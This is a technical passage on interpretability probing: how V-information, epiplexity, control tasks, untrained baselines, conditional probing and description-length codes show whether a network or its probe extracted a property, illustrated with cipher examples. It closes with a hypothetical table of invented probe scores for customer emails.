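Hewitt, the first author on that paper, developed the idea further in a blog post, *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*. He asks what it means to know a prime number, using an argument he credits to Aaronson (2013). One can describe a prime as 2^k − 1, for a suitable k, or as the next prime after 2^k − 1. For k = 13 these are 8191 and 8209. Each description picks out exactly one number, but Hewitt feels he knows only the first prime, because a simple calculation gives its digits, while finding the second requires a search. If the descriptions were of even numbers, he would feel he knew both.

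The example slightly overstates the work. Primes near 2^k are on average about 0.7k apart and fast primality tests exist, so the search is usually short, though nobody has proved that it always is.

Hewitt's second example concerns 3SAT, a type of logic puzzle. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes every clause true. Computer scientists conjecture that no algorithm solves all such puzzles in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the puzzle's size. Hewitt imagines three boxes that take in a formula:

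- The gold box outputs a satisfying assignment if there is one, and otherwise an assignment that fails.
- The unk box does the same but writes "blep" and "fren" for true and false, and a coin flip at its construction decided which word means which.
- The id box outputs a unique integer for each formula.

Hewitt's thesis is that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict", so he would say that the gold box knows about satisfiability and the id box doesn't. He thinks neural networks are often like the unk box, which has done nearly all the computation and leaves the probe only a simple translation.

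He also writes that the unk box's output has the same mutual information with satisfiability as the formula, but this is wrong if the box outputs only an assignment. The assignment "all true" satisfies "a or b or c" but not "not a or not b or not c". A reader who sees only the assignment doesn't know which formula the box received, and so can't tell whether that formula is satisfiable. The claim is correct if the box outputs the formula along with its answer. The reader can then quickly check every clause without knowing how the coin landed, because the formula is satisfiable exactly when at least one of the two readings of "blep" and "fren" satisfies every clause. But this decoder has to check the assignment as well as translate it, and a linear probe generally can't do the check.

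### Four ciphers

How much a decoder can read from encrypted data depends on the cipher and on where the key is. The simplest cipher combines each message bit y with a key bit k by exclusive-or, so the encrypted bit c equals y if k is 0 and the opposite of y if k is 1. Suppose we want to decode y, which is a fair coin flip.

If the sender uses the same key bit every time, c is either always equal to y or always its opposite. A linear probe can extract the full bit either way, using a positive weight in the first case and a negative weight in the second. The same is true of long messages with a fixed string of key bits. Undoing the mask means replacing some bits b with 1 − b, which a linear probe can absorb into its weights and constant. A fixed relabelling of words doesn't hinder the probe either if the input has one activation per word, since it only reorders the activations. It can hinder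 the probe if the input codes each word as a single number, because a linear probe can't undo an arbitrary reshuffling of numbers.

Suppose the sender flips a fair coin for a new key bit each time, and the decoder sees both c and k. This is the exclusive-or example again, so an MLP probe with two hidden units can recover y exactly, but a linear probe extracts no information about it. If the key is biased so that k is 1 only one time in ten, c agrees with y in 90% of cases, and a linear probe can extract 0.53 bits from c. Seeing k as well does not increase that amount.

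A strong cipher such as AES leaves no shortcut of this kind. AES mixes a 128-bit block with a key in at least ten rounds, each of which includes a nonlinear step. Suppose the sender encrypts random blocks with one fixed AES key, and y is the first bit of the original block. The mutual information between the encrypted block and y is 1 bit, because with the key fixed each encrypted block corresponds to exactly one original. Linear probes and small MLPs should get practically nothing, though cryptographers have no proof of this. Any family that contains the decryption function for this key gets the full bit.

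In the last case the sender again uses a new fair key bit each time, but the decoder sees only c. Cryptographers call this cipher a one-time pad. Whatever y is, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the two are independent and their mutual information is zero. Usable information is therefore also zero for every family, and no decoder or later layer can recover y from c.

| What the decoder sees | Linear probes | MLP probes with two hidden units | Circuits of up to a million logic gates | All functions |
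|---|---|---|---|---|
| c, with the same key bit every time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c and k, with a new key bit each time | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AES block, with the same key every time | about 0 | about 0 | 1 | 1 |
| c alone, with a new key bit each time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second and fourth rows describe the same cipher and differ only in whether the decoder is given k. This matters because researchers often give a probe only one token's vector. If a network kept c in one token's vector and k in another's, no probe on either vector alone could recover the message, but a fairly small probe on both could.

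### A decoder may exist that nobody can find

The table lists a full bit of usable information for AES with circuits of up to a million gates, which conflicts with the claim that encrypted text has approximately zero usable information. The claim holds if V contains only the kinds of models people use to classify text, since none of them contains the private key. It fails for many broader families that sound just as reasonable. When the key is fixed, decryption is a single function with the key written into it, like the 7 in "raise to the 7th power and take the remainder after dividing by 33". For AES, this function needs tens of thousands of logic gates. V-information is defined by the best function in the family, so it is high whenever the family contains this one, even if nobody knows the key. The claim also fails if V is all polynomial-time functions, the family Xu and colleagues use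 when they discuss one-way functions, because decryption with the right key is fast.

Cryptographers avoid the problem by defining security so that the attacker's algorithm is fixed before a random key is drawn. The definition of V-information uses the opposite order. It starts with the distribution of the data, including any fixed key, and then takes the infimum over functions, which allows the function to be chosen to fit that key.

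Drawing a new key pair for every message and including the public key in the input repairs the RSA example. The mutual information stays high, because the public key determines the private one. But no function of moderate size can store all the private keys, so if RSA is secure, usable information is close to zero for every efficient family. The sender must also add random padding to each message. Otherwise a decoder could encrypt a few likely messages with the public key and see which one matches the ciphertext.

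The original examples, with their single key, show that a good decoder can exist without being findable. A 128-bit AES key allows 2^128 possible decoders. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so after 150 examples probably only the right key would fit. A small training set therefore contains enough information to identify the decoder, but searching for it is impractical. A key with one wrong bit decodes no better than any other wrong key, so the training loss doesn't fall as gradient descent gets closer to the right one, and no publicly known method is much faster than trying the keys one by one.

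Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that V-information doesn't account for the number of examples needed to learn a decoder, which other measures include. In the AES case, though, examples are plentiful and the limit is computation. The error bound of Xu and colleagues doesn't help either, because it applies to the function that best fits the sample and assumes that someone can find it.

The gap can be just as wide for linear probes. Suppose the function that numbers every sentence gives the probe each number as a one-hot vector, with one entry for each sentence in a finite collection. A linear probe then has separate weights for each sentence, so some setting of the weights labels every sentence correctly, and the usable information equals the mutual information. But training on one sentence changes only that sentence's weights and the shared constants. The probe learns nothing specific about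 sentences outside its training set, so its held-out score would show no benefit from the representation.

Hewitt considers a related objection to his thesis, that it implies a network knows more once researchers invent a better way of extracting its knowledge. He replies that we can either accept this or say that the method existed before anyone thought of it, so that probing results are lower bounds on what the network knows. The second reply fits badly with his own examples. The function that decrypts a library of encrypted documents also exists before anyone finds it, so by this standard the encrypted library already makes its topics easy to predict. To keep the intuition that encryption makes them hard to predict, we have to count only decoders that someone could find with the available examples and computing power. Probing experiments do this in practice, since they report the loss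 of a probe that somebody managed to train. A result of zero bits therefore means only that training found no useful decoder, though the family may contain one.

### Pseudorandom data and epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues defined measures that follow the cryptographers' order and apply to data as a whole. They start from pseudorandom generators. A generator G is a fixed procedure that stretches a short random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits. It is pseudorandom if no polynomial-time test can distinguish its output from truly random bits with more than a negligible advantage. This also means that no polynomial-time method can predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Encryption can produce such strings. The software library Jax, for example, generates random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on with the seed as the key.

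Shannon's theory gives the output of a generator an entropy of at most k bits, however long the output is, because everything in it follows from the seed. For an observer who can't recover the seed, it looks like n bits. To capture this, Finzi and colleagues consider all programs P that assign probabilities to possible datasets X within a time limit T. They select the program P* that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

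where |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data with the program's help. The length of P* is the exact definition of epiplexity, S_T(X). The average number of bits needed for the data with P* is the time-bounded entropy, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to an observer with that time limit.

For polynomial-time observers, the n-bit output of a pseudorandom generator provably has a time-bounded entropy of nearly n bits and an epiplexity that stays close to a constant. If a generator stretches a random 256-bit seed into a million bits, the output's Shannon entropy is at most 256 bits, but its time-bounded entropy is close to a million. These numbers only illustrate the theorem, which concerns growing lengths. The deterministic computation has added almost a million bits of apparent randomness and practically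 no learnable structure. The result requires the seed to be random. If the seed is fixed, the output is a single string that a short program containing the seed can print, and the time-bounded entropy falls to zero.

Deterministic computation can also create structure. In one experiment, Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new value based on its current value and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models on datasets of 100 million tokens to predict the final row from the first.

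- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps only shift the row. The models learned this quickly, and both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
- With rule 30 the models made no progress. Time-bounded entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero.
- With rule 54 the loss kept falling slowly as training went on. Time-bounded entropy was moderate and epiplexity was high.

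The three programs are almost equally short and did the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn.

A second experiment resembles decryption with part of the key missing. The models had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with the first h cells of the starting row hidden. Even for someone who knows the rule, 2^h starting rows are equally likely, so the lowest possible loss is about h bits. The models reached this loss, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if they were in effect trying every possible starting row. For small h, epiplexity was higher than with nothing hidden, because the models had to learn to infer the missing cells. The program that generated the data never does this.

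Neither quantity refers to a chosen property, so the epiplexity of a collection of texts includes all the grammar, facts and style that a model could learn from it, whether or not they bear on a particular property such as parts of speech. Finzi and colleagues also define conditional versions for predicting a label Y from X. The conditional time-bounded entropy is close to V-entropy with V as the set of fast programs, except that a longer program is chosen only if its predictions improve enough to offset the extra length. You cannot tell from the conditional epiplexity alone whether the label is decodable. It is low both when the label is one of the activations, since a trivial program can copy it, and when a strong cipher with an unknown random key hides the label, since the best program just guesses from the label frequencies.

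Epiplexity also takes a lot of compute to estimate. One can measure the area under the training-loss curve or, more rigorously, train a second model on samples from the first and add up the differences between their predictions. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data that one could use directly in training.

Many number generators pass standard statistical tests for randomness but are not cryptographically pseudorandom, and neural networks can learn to predict some of them. A linear congruential generator multiplies the previous number by a constant, adds another constant and keeps the remainder after dividing by a modulus m. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that transformers learned to predict such generators with m as large as 2^32. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*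 (2025) extends this to permuted congruential generators, which scramble the output further and pass demanding tests with a much smaller m than linear congruential generators need. The number of outputs a model needed before its accuracy exceeded 90% grew with the square root of m.

### Networks that read enciphered text

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 trained or tested language models on encrypted input and examined the models' internal vectors. Two used a fixed relabelling, the easiest cipher in the table.

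Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Half of the games used ordinary move tokens, and the rest used the same tokens with their meanings scrambled in a fixed way. Linear probes could read the state of each square in both versions. The weights of the two sets of probes looked unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Applying one rotation per layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for randomly shuffled probes. The network had built two linearly readable copies of the same board representation, but a probe trained on one copy would need the rotation to read the other.

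In language models, such a double representation can prevent knowledge learned in one form from being used in the other. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained a 360-million-parameter model on English and on a second "language" that was English with every token number increased by a constant. They inserted invented facts into the training text and measured how much seeing a fact in one language helped the model answer questions about it in the other. On their scale, 100% means it helped as much as seeing the fact in the language of the question. The result was −2.6%, indistinguishable from zero, and a 7-billion-parameter model did no better.

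In the smaller model, the vectors for matching tokens had a similarity of 0.012, where 0 is the level for random pairings. Gaber and colleagues then fitted one linear map on 80% of the tokens, which raised the similarity to 0.56 on the remaining 20%. A researcher who knows which tokens match can therefore find a fairly good linear translation between the two languages, but ordinary training without those pairs does not connect the languages. When Gaber and colleagues mixed words from both languages in 60% of the documents, the similarity rose to 0.69 and the transfer of facts rose to 72%.

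A harder cipher uses a new substitution for every text. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested existing language models on prompts that contained solved examples of a task, with some of the words replaced. The reversible cipher gave a word the same substitute throughout the prompt, while the irreversible one drew a new random substitute each time the word appeared. With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B correctly judged the sentiment of 72.3% of Amazon reviews with the reversible cipher and 64.7% with the irreversible one. With 50 examples, the gap grew to ten percentage points. Across six models and four tasks, the reversible cipher was usually easier, though the gap was often small, and in two cases the irreversible cipher was slightly easier.

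Fang and colleagues also examined Llama's layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the vectors of an earlier layer. As a substitution recurred, the deeper layers began to rank the substitute above the original word as the next token. No such trend appeared with the irreversible cipher. They cautiously took this as a sign that the model was starting to decipher the text. Repetition is a simpler explanation, since only the reversible cipher repeats the same substitutes, and language models readily predict words that have already occurred in similar places. The gain in accuracy doesn't require deciphering either. If "today" stands for "love", a model can learn from the examples that reviews containing "today" are positive without working out the original word.

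Other studies tested decipherment directly. In *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (2025), a transformer trained on over 250,000 prompts, each with its own random key, learned to work out a new key from pairs of encrypted and plain letters in the prompt. It often correctly decoded letters that appeared in none of the pairs, which suggests that it also used the statistics of English. In a harder test in *Rashid* (2026), a general-purpose language model received enciphered text without being told the language or the cipher. The correct decoder is just a table of letters, but the model scored below 5 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures overlap with the original text. This score is close to chance.

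A model trained for the task can find a general method. In *ALICE*, Shen and Smith (2025) trained a 12-layer transformer with 85 million parameters to solve cryptograms. The training texts came from a collection of 500,000 English quotations, each encrypted with a random substitution of the alphabet's 26 letters. There are about 2^88 such substitutions. Texts of fewer than about 30 characters don't contain enough evidence to determine the right one, so even the mutual information between the encrypted and original text is incomplete, and the model often made five or more errors. From about 75 characters on, it made at most one error in over 90% of texts. A separate experiment limited the number of different ciphers in training. Training on 1,500 ciphers was enough for the model to solve new ones. With 1,000, it fitted its training data but did much worse on new ciphers.

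The network in this example really does create usable information from almost nothing. With a random key, every position in the encrypted text is equally likely to contain any letter, whatever the original letter is. So if the input has one activation per letter and position, the average input is the same for every original letter, and by the result from *LEACE*, a linear probe can extract nothing from the encrypted letters. It can use only the spaces and punctuation, which Shen and Smith left unencrypted.

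The researchers trained linear probes and MLP probes with one hidden layer to recover the text from each layer, then compared the counts of letter sequences in the recovered and original texts. In early layers, the text recovered by linear probes already matched the original's single-letter frequencies, but the counts of longer sequences became accurate only in later layers. Applying the model's own output step early, in a variant of the network, gave similar results. In one text, the word "imagination" came out as "icarination" after layer 8, "iralination" after layer 9 and correctly after layer 10. But matching letter frequencies is a weak test, because a text can have the right number of each letter and still have them in the wrong places.

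At the last layer, the linear probe and the MLP had almost equal similarities on single letters, 0.992 and 0.993. On sequences of eight letters, the MLP scored 0.843 and the linear probe 0.810. The model's own output step averages the vectors of all occurrences of the same encrypted letter, then applies a linear layer, and it makes almost no errors on long texts. Neither probe did this averaging, so both had to decode each position separately. The MLP's lead therefore doesn't show that the last layer holds part of the text in a form that only a nonlinear decoder can read.

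## When a rich probe succeeds, did the model or the probe do the work?

A rich probe can compute things that the network never computed. For example, it could recover the input text with SIPIT and then run a grammatical tagger on it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation loses nothing about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training examples can learn any task from it. In that case, the probe's success shows only that the representation preserves the information in the input.

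Researchers therefore compare the probe's score with another score that the network's training cannot explain. Several such comparisons exist, and they exclude different explanations.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A control task replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. Hewitt and Liang built one for part-of-speech tagging on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with 45 tags. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, matching the tag frequencies in the real data, and used it for every occurrence of the word, so "run" might be labelled a preposition everywhere. No language model could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to identify each word and memorise its tag. It can still do well on new sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on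 the control tags.

They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 with one layer of context-free word vectors and two context-sensitive layers above it. These are their results on the first context-sensitive layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Control tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

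The large MLP can learn almost any assignment of tags to words, so much of its 97.3% could come from memorising each word's usual tag. Its 0.1-point lead over the linear probe is not evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a nonlinear form. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the capacity to memorise and barely reduced accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, slightly lowered the MLP's selectivity, to 4.1.

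The results of the second task were harder to interpret. The probe had to find the word on which each word depends grammatically, while in the control task each word was assigned to attach either to itself or to the first or last word of the sentence. A bilinear probe, which multiplies the activations of two words together, reached 89.0% on the real task with a selectivity of 6.6. An MLP reached 92.3%, but it did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang nevertheless concluded that a bilinear probe cannot read some of the information about sentence structure, because the best MLP was still more accurate, at 92.8% against 91.0%, after they tuned the probes for selectivity. Their conclusion may be right, but selectivity cannot establish it, since a low value shows only that the probe could have succeeded by memorising.

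Pimentel and colleagues objected that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language partly means having memorised its words. For anyone worried about rich probes, a more serious problem is that selectivity can be high when the probe computes the property itself. Suppose a network passes on 20 random bits unchanged, and the property is whether the number of ones is odd. An MLP probe with 20 hidden units can compute this exactly. But it has fewer than 500 weights and cannot store arbitrary labels for the million or so possible patterns, so its accuracy on a control task that labels each pattern at random stays near 50%. The best such probe would therefore have a selectivity of almost 50 points, although the network only copied its input.

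Selectivity can also be low because the task resembles the control task. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, probed 25 language models for a word's lexeme (its base form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. In early layers, linear probes identified the lexeme with 80–100% accuracy, but their selectivity was close to zero. For inflection, selectivity was 40–60 points. Li and Subramani attributed the high lexeme accuracy mostly to surface correlations. But a word's lexeme, like its control label, depends almost entirely on its written form, so selectivity would be low even for a network that represented lexemes perfectly. Their comparison of probes is more informative. MLP probes were usually more accurate on lexemes than linear probes but less selective, so some of their extra accuracy probably came from memorising.

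A layer can be more selective than another simply because it makes words harder to identify, without making parts of speech any easier to read. On ELMo's second context-sensitive layer, the linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on real tags than on the first, but its selectivity was 5.4 points higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that individual words are harder to recognise in the second layer, so the probe can rely on them less. If neither layer loses information, the decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz implies that the difference in selectivity, measured in bits, comes entirely from how far the probe falls short on each task.

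Zhu and Rudzicz also tested whether selectivity agrees with the gain of Pimentel and colleagues, which scrambles the representation and keeps the labels. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 for English, 0.09 for French and 0.14 for Spanish. They called this high agreement because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gave correlations of only 0.06 to 0.18. All of these correlations are low, so a researcher may well choose a different probe depending on which criterion they use.

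The assumption that only the probe can learn the control labels can also fail. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that uses a prompt to get the tags from the language model itself. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests indicated the opposite. When the pretrained model does part of the decoding, its own ability to learn new associations contributes to the control score.

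A control task rules out only a shortcut that also works on its labels, so researchers have to design it for the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a vector taken from a model's written reasoning will lead to success when inserted into another run. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a vector's position. The control therefore shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the control by an average AUROC of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, a gap that position alone cannot explain.

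### The same probe on the raw input and on an untrained network

A researcher can also train the same probe on the raw input, with the labels unchanged. If it does equally well there, its success on a hidden layer is no evidence about what the network computed. The fair comparison for an MLP probe is an MLP probe on the input, since a linear probe might fail only because it can't compute a nonlinear step that the MLP could.

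The raw input is not always a sufficient baseline, because even random weights transform it. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) trained MLP probes on several trained LSTMs and on an untrained one with the same architecture. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a memory of earlier words. With probes trained on all the labelled data, about 50,000 sentences, the best trained network beat the untrained one by only 3 percentage points at predicting parts of speech. The lead was 8 points for supertags, a set of over 1,300 detailed grammatical categories.

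They suspected that the untrained network keeps neighbouring words recognisable, which lets the probe memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to name a nearby word from a single vector, and the probes did better on the untrained network than on any trained one. When they cut the labelled data for tagging to 1%, probes on the untrained network fell behind those on every trained network, and even behind a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. The probe on the untrained network had evidently learned much of the tagging itself, which took many examples.

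*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) shows how much an untrained network can contribute. An MLP probe tagged 91.3% of words correctly from ELMo's context-free word vectors and 97.8% from the first trained layer above them, a gain of 6.5 points. When Voita and Titov replaced the weights above the word vectors with random ones, the probe still reached 95.7%. Random weights mix information about neighbouring words into each vector, which accounts for 4.4 of the 6.5 points. "Untrained" can refer to quite different baselines, since this random network kept ELMo's trained word vectors, whereas Zhang and Bowman's had nothing trained in it.

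An example from chemistry shows why a random-label control cannot replace the untrained network. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025) used linear probes to read eleven properties from the representations of SynFlowNet, a network that designs molecules by choosing chemical reactions. The probes predicted molecular size almost perfectly (R² = 0.996) and a drug-likeness score less well (R² = 0.586). With shuffled labels, the classification probes fell to chance. But an untrained copy of the network gave an R² of 0.581 for drug-likeness, and no property gained more than 0.036 from training. Training clearly had an effect, since only the trained network can generate good molecules, but these probes did not detect it. The study used only one random initialisation, though the differences are so small that more would hardly change the conclusion.

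The shuffled labels in that study also differ from the control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, which measure how much a probe can memorise by giving a word the same random label every time it occurs. If every example gets its own random label, nothing carries over to new examples, and a probe of any size scores at chance on held-out data. Such a test can reveal leaks between training and test data, but it cannot measure a probe's capacity to memorise.

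Researchers now often run both baselines together. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), on networks for brain recordings, compares each pretrained model with an untrained twin and with a linear probe on the signal's strength in five frequency bands. It also warns that the training setup can make a baseline unfairly weak. When the researchers trained whole networks rather than probes, a shared learning rate left the twin, which started from random weights, undertrained and so exaggerated the benefit of pretraining. A weak input baseline causes the same problem, so *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model saw test questions during training, requires a probe to be compared with the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the texts.

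### Conditional probing

Subtracting a probe's score on a baseline from its score on a representation can hide information when the two reveal different parts of a property. Suppose a property has four equally likely labels, encoded as two bits, u and v, and the baseline reveals only u while the representation reveals only v. A linear probe extracts one bit from each, so the difference is zero, even though the representation provides the bit that the baseline lacks.

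Hewitt and colleagues solved this by giving the baseline to both probes. One probe receives the baseline B joined end to end with the representation φ(X). The other receives B joined with a vector of zeros, which fills the same space but carries no information. With cross-entropy as the measure of performance, the difference estimates conditional V-information:

I_V(φ(X) → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, φ(X))

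In the example with u and v, the probe with both inputs extracts two bits and the probe with only B extracts one, so the representation gets credit for one bit. It no longer loses credit for information it has discarded, because the probe can get that information from B.

This matters for parts of speech because most words are unambiguous. A layer that forgot the words but resolved every ambiguous case would look worse than plain word vectors. Hewitt and colleagues measured the two context-sensitive layers of ELMo with linear probes, using the context-free word vectors as the baseline. All values are in bits:

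| Property | Layer 1, subtraction | Layer 2, subtraction | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (17 tags) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For parts of speech, conditioning on the word vectors halves the gap between the layers, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits, so part of what the second layer seemed to lack was information the word vectors already provide. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion about word identity and directly measures the effect of word identity.

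In RoBERTa, a transformer with twelve layers above its word vectors, usable information about parts of speech declined in the later layers when measured with subtraction. With conditioning, only the information already available from the word vectors faded, and the information they lack remained accessible much deeper into the network. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but left the results for named entities and sentiment about the same.

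The sentiment row of the table gives an idea of the estimation error. A linear probe that sees both B and φ(X) can ignore B, so the true conditional value cannot be lower than the result of subtraction. For layer 1, however, the conditional estimate is 0.17 and subtraction gives 0.18, which must be due to estimation error. Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 bits between layers therefore deserve little weight.

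Conditioning also needs care with richer probes. If the baseline holds the key bit of the one-time pad and the representation holds the encrypted bit, conditional probing with an MLP measures a full bit of added information. The representation does add that bit to the baseline, but it doesn't encode the message on its own. Conditioning on word vectors also doesn't separate the effects of training from those of architecture, since even an untrained layer adds information about neighbouring words.

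### Charging the probe for what it has to learn

V-information doesn't measure how many examples a probe needs, and Zhang and Bowman's experiment suggests that this number helps show whether the model or the probe is responsible for the probe's success. Voita and Titov used an idea from data compression to turn it into a measure. Alice has representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and she wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If both already had the same trained probe, sending the labels would take as many bits as the probe's cross-entropy summed over all examples. But Bob doesn't have the probe, so the message needs extra bits to account for it. The minimum description length is the length of the shortest such message, and Voita and Titov estimated it in two ways.

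In the online code, Alice and Bob agree on a probe architecture and a training procedure. She sends the first t₁ labels without any model, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses it to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until the data runs out:

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1)

Here pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next block. If the probe learns from few examples, the later blocks become cheap early on and the code is short. The variational code instead pays for the weights directly:

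L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σ log₂ p(y | h)]

α is a distribution over weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training, over which the second term takes its average. Weights that need little precision cost little to send.

On ELMo's context-free word vectors, an MLP with two hidden layers of 1,000 units was more accurate on the control tags than on the real parts of speech, 96.3% against 93.7%, so selectivity was negative. But the online code needed 302,000 bits for the control tags and only 173,000 for the real ones, or roughly 0.32 and 0.18 bits per word. The variational code gave a similar result, with 267,000 bits for the control tags and 163,000 for the real ones. This method also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need. It left 33 and 49 units in the final two layers of the probe for the real tags, compared with 214 and 137 for the control tags. A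 small probe can predict the real tags because they follow regularities in the vectors, but a probe needs more units to memorize the control tags word by word. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task eight times, but the control tags never had the shorter code.

Code length also separated trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy did. On ELMo's first context-sensitive layer, part-of-speech accuracy was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, while the online codes were 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The online and variational codes generally agreed, but they differed on the second layer for coreference, the task of deciding whether two expressions refer to the same thing. There, the variational code was slightly shorter with random weights (54,300 bits) than with trained ones (56,800), while the online code was shorter with trained weights.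 Voita and Titov do not discuss this exception.

Description length doesn't remove the need to choose a probe family, as Hewitt and colleagues pointed out. It also counts only what the probe learns from the labels. If Alice and Bob agree in advance to use SIPIT and a finished tagger, neither adds to the length of the message, so the code is short even for an untrained network. Researchers still use the online code, as in *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025), and usually start the probe from random weights, which avoids this problem.

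Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, objected that code length depends on the size of the dataset, because every additional example adds bits even after the probe has learned all it can. Their surplus description length subtracts the bits that the best possible predictor would still need, leaving only the bits due to learning. That best predictor is usually unknown, so Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, subtract the final model's loss on test data instead. They want to know whether further training brings out an ability that a language model already has or teaches it a new one. For purely random labels, the ordinary code is as long as it can be, but the excess is near zero because the model learns nothing that carries over to new data.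 The excess is also small when the model could already do the task, so the test loss is needed to tell the two cases apart.

Pimentel and Cotterell measured the same learning process at a single point. They imagined the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d_N of N labelled examples. Bayesian mutual information is

I(R → T | d_N) = H(T | d_N) − H(T | R, d_N)

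Both terms on the right are cross-entropies, the agent's average surprise at labels drawn from the true distribution. The agent predicts the property T without the representation R in the first term and with R in the second. Before the agent has seen any examples, the value is zero if R doesn't affect its predictions. As N grows, the value converges, under some technical conditions, to V-information, where V is the set of all predictors the prior doesn't rule out. If these include the true distribution, it converges to mutual information. For N in between, the value can be negative, because an agent with few examples may draw wrong conclusions from a representation.

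Pimentel and Cotterell observed this in English dependency labelling. They trained probes on 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to the whole collection. With few labels, BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and ALBERT, gave negative values, meaning the agent would have predicted better from the label frequencies alone. The simpler fastText vectors already helped. Pimentel and Cotterell explained that long vectors let a probe overfit easily when its prior is weak. Their approximation may also have contributed, because they used only the most probable setting of the probe's weights. Averaging over all plausible settings, as the theory requires, would usually give less confident predictions. With more data, ALBERT became the most informative representation in English.

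The experiments also included random word vectors, which identify each word just as fastText vectors do, so both have the same mutual information with the property. In part-of-speech tagging, the curve for random vectors slowly approached the one for fastText, most clearly in English. The gap between the curves at N examples measures how much easier fastText makes the task for a probe with that much data.

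### Reading a set of scores

In this hypothetical example, a network is trained on customer emails, and probes predict six properties of an email. Each property is true of half the emails, so a probe can extract at most one bit about each. We train linear and MLP probes on the raw words, on a middle layer of an untrained copy of the network, and on the same layer of the trained network. The invented scores below are usable information in bits, measured on held-out emails, with an error of about 0.02.

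| Property of the email | Linear, raw input | Linear, untrained | Linear, trained | MLP, raw input | MLP, untrained | MLP, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a refund | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Mentions exactly one of two products | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Order and delivery fall in the same month | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Complains about a late delivery | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
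| Is sarcastic | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Contradicts itself | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.60 |

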